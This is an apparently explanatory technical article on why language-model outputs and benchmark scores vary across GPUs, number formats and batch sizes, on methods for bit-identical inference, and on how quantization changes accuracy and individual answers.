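On A100s alone, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16 across six settings that differed in the number of GPUs and the batch size. The best and worst scores were about 17 percentage points apart, though the standard deviation was only 5.4 points. In FP32 the model solved 13 problems in all six settings. It did the same with LayerCast, the team's own method, which stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32.

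Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. The small number of problems also explains much of the contrast with MATH500. If answers changed independently, going from 30 questions to 500 would by itself cut the standard deviation to about a quarter, from 9.15 points to about 2.2. The measured figure for MATH500 was 1.04.

The texts varied much more than the scores. Across the 12 settings, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced more than one text for 99.6 percent of MATH500 questions in BF16, 86 percent in FP16 and 5.8 percent in FP32. On the hardest programming problems, it produced more than one text for 24 percent of questions even in FP32.

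On AIME, this model's texts first differed at token 46 on average in BF16 and at token 430 in FP16. FP16 numbers are eight times closer together, so *d* should be about an eighth as large. If small leads are spread fairly evenly, about an eighth as many tokens are at risk of changing, and the first difference should come about eight times later. In the measurements, it came about nine times later on AIME and five to eight times later on the other tests.

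Such a delay makes little difference to an answer thousands of tokens long. In each 16-bit format, both reasoning models produced more than one text for every AIME problem. This may be why FP16 was not always steadier than BF16. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a standard deviation of 6.00 points in FP16 and 4.60 in BF16. With 12 settings and 30 problems, a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

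The length figures are standard deviations for each question, averaged over the test. Runs that reached the 32,768-token limit may account for part of the 9,190 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but even on the easier MATH500 its figure in BF16 was 2,774, compared with 53 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reasoning models generate more tokens, so their outputs have more chances to diverge, and Yuan and colleagues found that their top two tokens often had nearly equal probabilities. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues, who capped outputs at 256 tokens in their main tests, found that reasoning models gave identical text in BF16 and FP16 on 10 to 15 percentage points fewer prompts than other models of the same size.

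The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at the same batch size, and found that token probabilities varied less at larger batch sizes. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on a single GPU and found that the probabilities varied more at larger batch sizes. These are different measurements, and neither gives a general rule for choosing a batch size.

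Averaging over many random samples makes the score more stable. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem, the average accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across six settings of 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 answers, it was 0.37 in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so BF16 no longer looked worse. The individual answers can still differ from one setting to another, which matters to a user who receives only one of them.

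### Stable totals and changing answers

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in a score. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, it solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. Despite these 19 flips, its accuracy was 27 percent in BF16 and 28 percent in FP16. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 66 percent of the problems, flipped on only 2 percent.

*Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same effect in diffusion language models, which start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, predicting many at once. The team ran two 8-billion-weight models, LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, in BF16, FP16 and INT8, an 8-bit integer format. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, LLaDA's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points across the three formats.

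Individual answers still changed. On a question about what is likely in regions where the prevailing wind blows from the ocean to the shore, LLaDA answered "frequent hurricanes" in INT8 and "cold temperatures" in the other two formats. The correct answer was "heavier rainfall". All three runs were wrong, so a count of flips between right and wrong would not include this change. Fang and colleagues therefore count changes in the answer itself. For each question, they find the most common answer across the settings and calculate the share of settings that gave a different one, which is one third here.

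Fang and colleagues also treat "sample-level" standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 as evidence of instability, but this is less convincing because they calculate them across different questions in a fixed setting. If a model gets 73.5 percent of questions right and each answer scores 1 or 0, the standard deviation across questions is about 0.44 even if no answer ever changes. They report 0.438 for LLaDA at that accuracy. Their examples and counts of changed answers are better evidence.

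Total scores sometimes changed too. Moving LLaDA between A100 and H100 GPUs changed its HumanEval score by about 3 points, or 5 of the 164 programming problems.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 13 billion weights, and Yuan and colleagues did no large-scale tests above 70 billion. Size alone may not matter much, since Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied by similar amounts in four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion weights. They suggest that differences in stability between models come mainly from how often several tokens have similar probabilities and how long the answers are.

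Karvonen and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nearly all tokens matched when both installations used the same H200 setup, but only 95 to 98 percent matched when the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the software differed. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A small numerical change could send a token through a different sub-network and so change the logits by much more than rounding alone would, which may explain why this model was more sensitive than the 8-billion-weight ones.

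Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment on a much larger model by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding and the same software, and got 80 different texts. This confirms that large models diverge too, but it doesn't show how much their test scores change. As a first check that takes little compute, Fu and colleagues propose running a model once and counting the tokens for which another token was nearly as probable. This works for any model whose token probabilities are available.

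## Making results bit-identical across machines

A developer who wants test results to hold on another machine can try to remove the numerical differences. The available methods vary in how much of the runtime they hold constant. Some only make results repeatable on one server, while others produce bit-identical results on chips from different manufacturers.

### The same answer under any server load

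Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the different answers a shared server can give to the same prompt under greedy decoding to varying batch size. People often blame GPU threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels in language models rarely have threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers.

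Three operations in a language model need batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. They are matrix multiplication, normalization (which rescales a token's numbers by their overall size) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to compile one version of the kernel and use it for every batch size. Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and in a long text they are too slow to compute without splitting them into pieces. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces rather than their number. For 1,000 earlier tokens, its kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and fewer when it is busy.

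The company tested these kernels with the prompt that had produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs. In those earlier runs, all the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Richard Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The matrix multiplications ran about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS. In a whole-server test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after Thinking Machines improved the attention kernel. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, later measured 24 to 36 percent lower throughput in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models. With a batch of 11 ordinary requests, their server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed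 a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

A server can avoid special kernels by keeping the shape of the batch constant. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) pads each prompt to a standard width and always processes the same number of prompts together, so the library always runs the same kernels in the same way. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the other prompts in the batch and comparing the outputs for one protected prompt. The text matched in 53 percent of comparisons with ordinary batching and in all of them with BlockLock. In vLLM, another serving program, BlockLock added 5 to 7 percent to the average response time, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. BlockLock does not guarantee the same output at a different batch size.

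Keeping batches constant makes results repeatable only if each kernel returns the same output every time it gets the same input. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt by itself on an H100 and got different texts across runs until they switched off the attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. At step 280 of one run, a logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which are adjacent values in BF16, and two tokens had swapped places in the ranking.

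With all these methods, a different chip or software version can still change the result. A batch-invariant kernel compiled for another GPU may use a different matrix instruction, and BlockLock's guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the type or number of GPUs.

### Checking fast answers against a fixed replay

LLM-42 does the extra work only for requests that need repeatable answers. The server first generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels but withholds them from the user. It then runs the model again over a fixed number of those tokens in a single pass. This pass always has the same shape, so it always uses the same reduction order.

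Suppose the fast kernels produce "in", "New" and "York", but the replay produces "in" and then "Queens". The server releases "in" and "Queens", discards "New" and "York", and continues from there. Each replay yields at least one token that the server can release, so generation always advances. The server also overwrites the intermediate values stored for these tokens with those from the replay, because small differences in them could change a later token even if the text so far was correct.

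The replay is faster than generating the tokens again one by one because the GPU can process them in parallel. Longer replays use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work after a mismatch. When Gond and colleagues replayed 32 tokens at a time, the server recomputed about 7 percent of tokens, compared with 46 percent for replays of 256. They therefore grouped short stretches from several requests into one replay. When each replay covered 64 tokens from each of eight requests, and every request had to be repeatable, the server recomputed between zero and 11 percent of tokens across eight workloads.

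When one of 11 requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary server's 931. When all requests had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6 percent slower on the other. Gond and colleagues tested it only on H100s. The replay still relies on the vendor's matrix kernels, so a server with A100s could give repeatable answers that differ from those of the H100s.

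### Making disagreements rare

Getting identical results from different GPUs requires either smaller rounding errors or a common order of operations. LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues developed after their tests in twelve settings, reduces the errors. Running a model entirely in FP32 would also reduce them, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. LayerCast stores the weight matrices of the linear layers in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before multiplying the layer's input by it. This takes 34 percent less memory than running entirely in FP32. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of questions produced more than one text.

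LayerCast does not fix the order in which numbers are summed. It passes the converted matrices to cuBLAS, which never produced bit-identical results on all three GPUs in tests by Cooper and colleagues. The generated texts usually match only because the remaining numerical differences are smaller than the gap between the scores of the top two tokens.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often that lead is too small. Of 2.6 million tokens, about 1 percent had a lead below 0.1, and about 0.01 percent had a lead below 0.001. Moving to another GPU typically changed the lead by 0.063 in BF16, but by only 0.00002 to 0.00004 with LayerCast. When the change is small, the share of tokens at risk is roughly proportional to its size, so higher precision makes disagreements rarer, but only exactly equal results prevent them all.

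### Fixing every addition

ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues' own method, keeps LayerCast's formats but replaces the vendor's kernels for the linear layers, which do most of the model's arithmetic. It imposes four rules:

- **Use only standard arithmetic.** Every step is an FP32 fused multiply-add on the GPU's ordinary circuits, not its matrix units. On layers that process long prompts, this typically takes 5.6 times as long as TF32, but LayerCast also does without the matrix units.
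- **Do not tune on the device.** The dimensions of the multiplication alone determine the kernel's settings, whereas the autotuner had often chosen different ones on different GPUs. Compared with the fastest settings the team found, the fixed ones took 1.4 percent longer at the median and 22 percent longer in the worst case, leaving aside one artificial test shape.
- **Split sums in a fixed way.** The length of the sum, *K*, determines the number of pieces. One program adds up each piece in order, and a second kernel then adds the pieces from first to last. This rule costs no speed.
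- **Ignore the batch size.** For up to 64 inputs, the order of additions is the same whatever their number. At a batch size of 32, retuning the kernel for each batch size would save 2 to 9 percent of the multiplication time on the A100 and H100.

Together, the rules make every GPU carry out the same sequence of standard operations for each output number, so the linear layers returned identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. For untested inputs, the guarantee depends on the rules and on each chip implementing the IEEE 754 standard correctly.

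ReproFuse is also faster than LayerCast. While a model generates text, the GPU spends much of its time reading weights from memory. LayerCast writes an FP32 copy of each matrix to memory and then reads that copy. ReproFuse halves the memory traffic by reading the BF16 weights directly and converting them inside the processor. ReproFuse completed the tests 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S.

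The team then ran three complete models on four tests of mathematics and science, using one GPU at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the three GPU types did not all produce the same text, as a range across the four tests.

| Model | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89–100 | 0–0.51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31–87 | 0 | 0 |
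| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71–100 | 0–0.51 | 0–0.08 |

The 0.08 percent is a single problem, in which the top two choices for one token were exactly tied on the H100, while on the other GPUs one led by about four millionths. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel in the model's first layer. ReproFuse does not cover attention, normalization, the rotary embeddings that encode each token's position, or the sampler that picks each token.

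These gaps matter more than the table suggests. The top token's lead was bit-identical at 98.4 percent of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6 percent in comparisons with the H100. Under ReproFuse, agreement between the H100 and the other GPUs therefore still depends on differences being too small to affect the output, as it does under LayerCast. The typical difference under ReproFuse was about a fifth as large as under LayerCast.

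A difference in prompts can look like a difference in hardware. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs before and after midnight give the model different prompts. In tests that spanned two days, up to 37.6 percent of prompts seemed to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date in their reported experiments. Anyone comparing two machines should first check that both received exactly the same tokens.

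The same approach can work across chips from different makers. *OPEN-1B* describes RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that returns identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs, and x86 and ARM processors. RepOps rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, while ReproFuse rounds once, and either method works if every machine uses it. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

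Unlike ReproFuse, RepOps covers every operation in a model. Gensyn used it throughout its auditable training run, which produced a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Most of that model's matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers, so the order of addition doesn't affect their results.

### Why integers do not need a fixed order

Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so a computer gets the same total in any order as long as the total fits in its register. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) calculate that a signed 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 products of signed 8-bit numbers, because each product is at most 16,384 and the total can reach about 2.1 billion. A layer that adds up 4,096 products needs at most about a thirtieth of that range.

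One set of tests used Raspberry Pi computers, which have ARM processors. With a small image classifier in FP32, switching to another set of kernels on the same board changed the output for all 1,000 test images, although no image changed class. An 8-bit version gave identical outputs in all five combinations of board and kernels. Two larger classifiers also gave identical outputs on two ARM processors for 500 images each, even though the processors apparently used different instructions to multiply.

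Overflow can make the result depend on the order of addition again if the processor clips totals that are too large to the largest value it can hold. If the total instead wraps round to the smallest value, the result may be wrong but is the same in every order. One x86 instruction adds two products and clips the result to 32,767. With the products 18,000, 18,900, −18,000 and 0, pairing the first two gives 36,900, which the processor clips to 32,767, so the final total is 14,767. Pairing 18,000 with −18,000 gives the correct total, 18,900. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra attribute differences between x86 machines to this instruction, but they rely on Intel's documentation and ran no x86 tests. Newer Intel processors have an instruction that adds the products directly into a 32-bit total.

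A complete language model also needs operations such as square roots and exponentials, which most software computes in floating point. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, replaces them with integer square roots and lookup tables. Karim also had to fix the size of every integer, the rounding rule, the treatment of overflow and the order of the rescaling steps, because using integers alone does not make results bit-identical.

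With all of these fixed, a model with 0.5 billion weights produced logits with the same hash on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor. Karim then split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion weights, across three computers, none of which had enough memory for the whole model. Given a prompt asking for the capital of France, the three computers produced the same seven tokens as a single computer that loaded parts of the model from disk as needed. The hashes also matched after each of the 46 layers.

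That short answer took more than ten minutes, and Karim does not claim that the method is faster than floating point. It does not save memory either, because it stores each weight in about 19 bits. On GPUs, Karim has shown identical bits only for a single matrix multiplication. The software also scales each layer's inputs according to the largest value among them, so adding another prompt to the batch, or dividing the same prompt differently, can change the rounding and therefore the result.

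### What identical outputs allow a developer to conclude

Two machines can produce the same wrong output. In the Raspberry Pi tests, the 8-bit version of one classifier, MobileNetV2, chose a different class from the FP32 version for 40 of 500 images. The 40 changes were the same on both processors, so comparing the processors' outputs would not have revealed them.

In another case from Karim's work, six computers in three locations jointly ran OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and produced exactly the same hash as one computer. But the software used a normalization constant ten times smaller than the published model's. With that constant, it matched the published model in only 45.5 percent of decisions about which sub-networks should process a token. After Karim corrected the constant, the figure rose to 99 percent. Comparing hashes could not have revealed the mistake, because every computer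 was running the same faulty version.

If a model returns identical bits on every machine, test results from one machine apply to the others, and the developer doesn't have to choose a tolerance or repeat the benchmark. This holds only for tests of the reproducible version, because ReproFuse and Karim's integer software do not return the same bits as the ordinary versions of their models. In a test of 512 positions, Karim's version of the 0.5-billion-weight model chose the same top token as the floating-point version at 509. A developer who evaluates the ordinary version and then switches to the reproducible runtime still has to show that the earlier results apply. The developer can avoid this only by adopting the reproducible runtime before the evaluation begins.

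## What quantization changes and how far accuracy moves

Quantization changes a model's weights, whereas a reproducible runtime makes every machine calculate the same outputs from one set of weights. Developers accept the change because it saves memory. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released language models, the weights of the largest model take up 706 GiB in BF16 and 214 GiB in a 4-bit version (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes).

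### Rounding weights to sixteen levels

With *b* bits, a computer can store 2ᵇ different whole numbers, so 4 bits give 16 levels. The simplest scheme spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and the largest weight. The distance between two levels is the scale *s*, and the smallest weight serves as the offset *z*:

*s* = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Q(*w*) = *s* × round((*w* − *z*) / *s*) + *z*

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the rounding in this form, where Q(*w*) replaces the weight *w*.

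Suppose the weights run from −0.30 to 0.45. The range is 0.75 and 16 levels have 15 steps between them, so the step size *s* is 0.05. A weight of 0.13 lies 0.43 above the offset, which is 8.6 steps. The software stores the whole number 9, and the runtime later converts it to −0.30 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.15. The weight has changed by 15 percent. Rounding it to BF16 would change it by at most 0.4 percent.

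One large weight makes the steps coarser for all the others. If the largest weight were 2.70, *s* would be 0.20 and the 0.13 would become 0.10. Software therefore divides the weights into groups, often of 32, 64 or 128, and gives each group its own scale and offset. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight in groups of 64 and a full bit in groups of 32.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) measured the benefit of smaller groups using the probability that a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B assigned to the original model's replies. Quantization lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.144 with groups of 64 and by 0.108 with groups of 32.

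### A fixed change

Yuan and colleagues found that averaging over many answers mostly removes the effect of chip differences on a score. Quantization error does not average out, because a weight rounded from 0.13 to 0.15 stays at 0.15 in every run, for every input and on every chip. More runs give a better estimate of the quantized copy's accuracy, which may differ from the original's.

In Kaya's tests of two models, regenerating 100 replies from the same BF16 weights in the same runtime gave identical text every time. Copies with 8-bit weights assigned the original's replies almost exactly the same probability as the original did, but for three models, only 8, 35 and 7 percent of the copies' own replies were identical to the original's.

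Quantization usually changes a single weight by far more than a chip's rounding error, but its effect on which tokens the model chooses can be more modest. The AI company Reflection compared Beam, its own 501-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, with a 4-bit version. Given the same preceding text, the two versions preferred different tokens at 3.2 percent of positions (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Karvonen and colleagues had found 2 to 5 percent when they moved another mixture-of-experts model between GPUs and libraries, so for this type of model, quantization can have about as much effect as a change of GPU or library.

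### Weights, activations and calibration data

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in fewer bits but keeps the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, at 16 bits. The runtime converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so this saves memory and the time needed to read it, but the arithmetic is still 16-bit. If the activations are also reduced to a few bits, the chip can use faster low-precision circuits. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations and W4A4 for 4 bits in both.

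Activations are harder to round than weights because they change with every input and often include a few very large values, which widen the range that the rounded values must cover. When Wee and colleagues used plain rounding to reduce both weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4) in Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy on 11 tests fell from 68.0 to 34.9 percent. OSTQuant kept it at 65.3 percent. Such methods multiply the weights *W* by a matrix *T* and the activations *X* by its inverse. At full precision the product is the same, because *WX* = (*WT*)(*T*⁻¹*X*), but a well-chosen *T* evens out the large values before rounding.

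To isolate the effect of activations, *K2-Horizon* tests its largest model with the same 4-bit weights and three activation formats. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations, fell by 0.07 with 8-bit, and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit. These are single runs, and rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model, so the rise suggests that chance alone can move the average by as much as the reported loss. *K2-Horizon* nevertheless attributes the loss to the activations. The team released the version with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) because NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs multiply in 4 bits only when both are 4-bit.

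A runtime can calculate the scale for activations separately for each input. To fix a scale in advance, engineers need calibration data, sample inputs that they run through the original model to record the values that occur. Many methods also use these data to decide how to round the weights. Wee and colleagues used 128 samples of Wikipedia text. Reflection used 1,000 recordings of long tasks, each 32,768 tokens long and mostly in software engineering, because it built Beam for that kind of work.

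Calibration is less reliable for mixture-of-experts models. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each token passes through only 8 of 192 sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. A rarely used expert may not receive its largest inputs during calibration, and the runtime would then clip those inputs when the model is in use. The team therefore sent every calibration token through every expert. This can make a scale larger than necessary and round small values more coarsely, but the team considered clipping worse.

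All these methods quantize a finished model. In quantization-aware training, developers instead train the model further while applying rounding. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) explains that the model computes its outputs with rounded weights and activations, while the gradients, which are used to update the weights, stay in high precision. The weights can then adapt to the rounding. This requires more computation than quantizing a finished model, and it ideally uses the original training data.

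### Methods and formats

GPTQ and AWQ are common ways to choose the rounded weights. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output on the calibration data changes as little as possible. GPTQ does not solve the problem of large activations, and it reached only 36.5 percent at W4A4 in Wee and colleagues' test. AWQ uses calibration data to find the weights that multiply the largest activations. It scales these weights up before rounding to reduce their relative error, and scales the activations down to match.

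GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on personal computers. It offers many kinds of quantization, which *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) compares. Q4_K_M keeps some of the weight matrices at 6 bits, and Kaya's Q4_K_M files used about 5 bits per weight despite the 4 in the name. IQ4_XS spaces its 16 levels unevenly and stores a 6-bit scale for every 32 weights.

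MXFP4 and NVFP4 store each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number with a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. These levels are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. In MXFP4, each group of 32 weights shares a power-of-two scale, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. In NVFP4, each group of 16 shares an 8-bit floating-point scale, for 4.5 bits per weight, and a further scale applies to the whole matrix.

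If the largest weight in a block is 0.45, the ideal scale is 0.45 / 6 = 0.075. MXFP4 can use 1/16, which cuts the largest weight to 0.375, or 1/8, which spaces the levels more widely than necessary. NVFP4 can use a scale close to 0.075.

A method that raises accuracy with one format may lower it with another. In the W4A4 tests in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026), GPTQ raised average accuracy by 1.32 percent with MXFP4 and 0.78 percent with NVFP4. Rotating the values in blocks of 32, one way to choose the matrix *T*, raised accuracy by 1.17 percent with MXFP4 but lowered it by 0.45 percent with NVFP4.

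Developers also choose which layers to quantize. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the experts hold 97 percent of the weights. Storing only the experts in an 8-bit floating-point format left the average score almost unchanged. Also storing attention and the other dense layers in this format saved only 6 GiB more and lowered the average by 0.88 points. These were also single runs, but the ranking was the same when averaged across five earlier versions of the model.

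### Accuracy by bit width, size and task

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests 76 quantized configurations with 16-bit activations and reports how much of the original model's advantage over guessing each quantized copy keeps. For example, if guessing scores 25 percent on a test, the original 75 percent and the copy 65 percent, the copy keeps 40 points of the original's 50-point advantage, or 80 percent. The table gives this percentage for Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ.

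| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

At 4 bits, the smallest model lost almost a third of its advantage and the largest lost about 2 percent. At 2 bits, all five models scored close to guessing.

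The quantization method and the task matter most at 3 bits. For Llama 3 8B, plain rounding kept 39 percent of the advantage, GPTQ 68 percent and AWQ 73 percent. SPQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision, kept 89 percent. With GPTQ, the model kept 85 percent on commonsense questions but about 60 percent on knowledge and reasoning.

Size had a similar effect in the K2-Horizon models. Quantizing to Q4_K_M lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 5.3 points for the model with 0.9 billion weights, 6.9 points for the one with 3.7 billion and 2.1 points for the one with 7 billion. The quantized models with 32 and 36 billion weights scored slightly higher than their originals, probably by chance. The team warns that these tests are weak evidence of accuracy at the models' full context length, which is 512,000 tokens for all but the smallest.

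A quantized copy with more bits can be less accurate than one with fewer. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3 percent in BF16 and 92.1 percent with 4-bit weights, but only 65.1 percent with 8-bit weights. Eight bits allow much finer steps than four, so the particular 8-bit scheme or its software probably caused the drop.

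Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Using 8 bits for weights and activations, or 4 bits for weights alone, typically lowered accuracy by about 1 percent or less, while 3-bit weights often lowered it by more than 3 percent. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on competition mathematics as on school mathematics.

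In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues found that 3-bit quantization with AWQ cut the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500 from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and lengthened its average reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The longer output undoes much of the saving, because the copy is about a fifth of the original's size but generates 4.5 times as much text. With 3-bit GPTQ, the model still scored 71.6 percent and averaged 6,800 tokens. A related model with 14 billion weights lost only 4.0 percent of accuracy on average under 3-bit AWQ.

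The small model could solve many of the problems it got wrong. In 139 of its 265 failures under AWQ, the correct answer appeared in the working but the model did not settle on it, compared with 19 of 72 failures for the original. Quantization changed the token probabilities most where the original was already uncertain, often at words such as "wait" and "but" that open a new line of reasoning. When Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 such tokens, the working became 12 to 23 percent shorter on average, and in most cases accuracy held steady or improved.

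### Flips behind an unchanged score

Flips can cancel out in a quantized copy's score, as they did between number formats. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. Suppose the original answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The copy gets 50 of these wrong but 50 of the other 300 right. Its accuracy is still 70 percent, although 100 answers, or 10 percent, have flipped.

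Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused very few flips. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps, 12 to 30 percent of answers flipped with the 8-bit and 4-bit versions they tried.

Quantization turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, because wrong answers change more often. This offsets the fact that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer on a four-option question can move to three other options, only one of which is right. Wrong answers change more often because the model's lead for them is usually smaller. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 2 70B gave its top option an average lead in probability of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was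 wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

If a model answered 600 questions right and 400 wrong, those rates would make 30 of the right answers wrong and change 53 of the wrong ones. If half of those 53 changed to the right option, the model would gain about 26 right answers. Dutta and colleagues found that the share changing to the right option is typically above one third, since the remaining options are not equally plausible.

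Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express the link between flips and accuracy as a formula:

copy's score = original's score + *V*(2*f* − 1) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of questions, *V* the number of flips and *f* the share of flips that are gains. In the example with 1,000 questions, *V* is 100 and *f* is 0.5, so the score does not move. If only 30 of the 100 flips were gains, the score would fall by 4 percentage points.

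### Distances between probabilities

Accuracy and flips require questions with known answers. To compare models on any other text, a tester can give both the same passage and measure how far apart their probabilities for the next token are. If the original assigns probability *p*(*v*) to token *v* and the copy assigns *q*(*v*), two common measures are

KL divergence = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

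total variation = ½ Σᵥ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

The tester averages either total variation or KL divergence over all positions in the text. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the copy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the total variation is 0.05 and the KL divergence is 0.005. If the copy instead gives each token 0.50, the total variation doubles to 0.10, but the KL divergence roughly quadruples to 0.020.

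This difference affects how well each measure predicts changed tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies with the 19 models they came from. The share of positions with a different top token was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. That share also grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and text. At a KL divergence of 0.029, then, between 2 and 10 percent of top tokens could change. Reflection measured that divergence for its 4-bit version of Beam, where 3.2 percent of tokens changed.

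Neither distance shows whether the changes make answers better or worse. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized copies of one Qwen model. Across all 28, copies with a higher KL divergence usually scored lower (rank correlation −0.72), but among the 17 copies closest to the original, the correlation was zero. In that group, the divergence still tracked the number of flips (correlation 0.94), but it did not show how many of those flips were improvements.

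Reflection nevertheless used KL divergence to choose among four 4-bit versions of Beam. Scores on individual benchmarks varied by up to 3.2 points between versions, but too erratically to rank them. KL divergence, measured over 2.1 million tokens, was lowest for the same version on nearly all the test texts. Reflection wanted the copy closest to the original, which need not be the one with the highest score.

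The choice of measure depends on what a developer wants to know. Accuracy on a representative test shows whether the quantized copy does a task well enough. Counting flips among the tests the original passed shows how many of them the copy still passes, which matters more to a developer who wants to rely on the original's test results. Distances between the two models' outputs also cover ordinary text that no benchmark grades, but they don't show which changes matter. Refusal of harmful requests needs separate tests.

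### Models released in 4 bits

Some developers release a model in low precision from the start. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran the later stages of training with the expert weights, which make up more than 90 percent of all weights, in MXFP4. The larger model has 117 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file and fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

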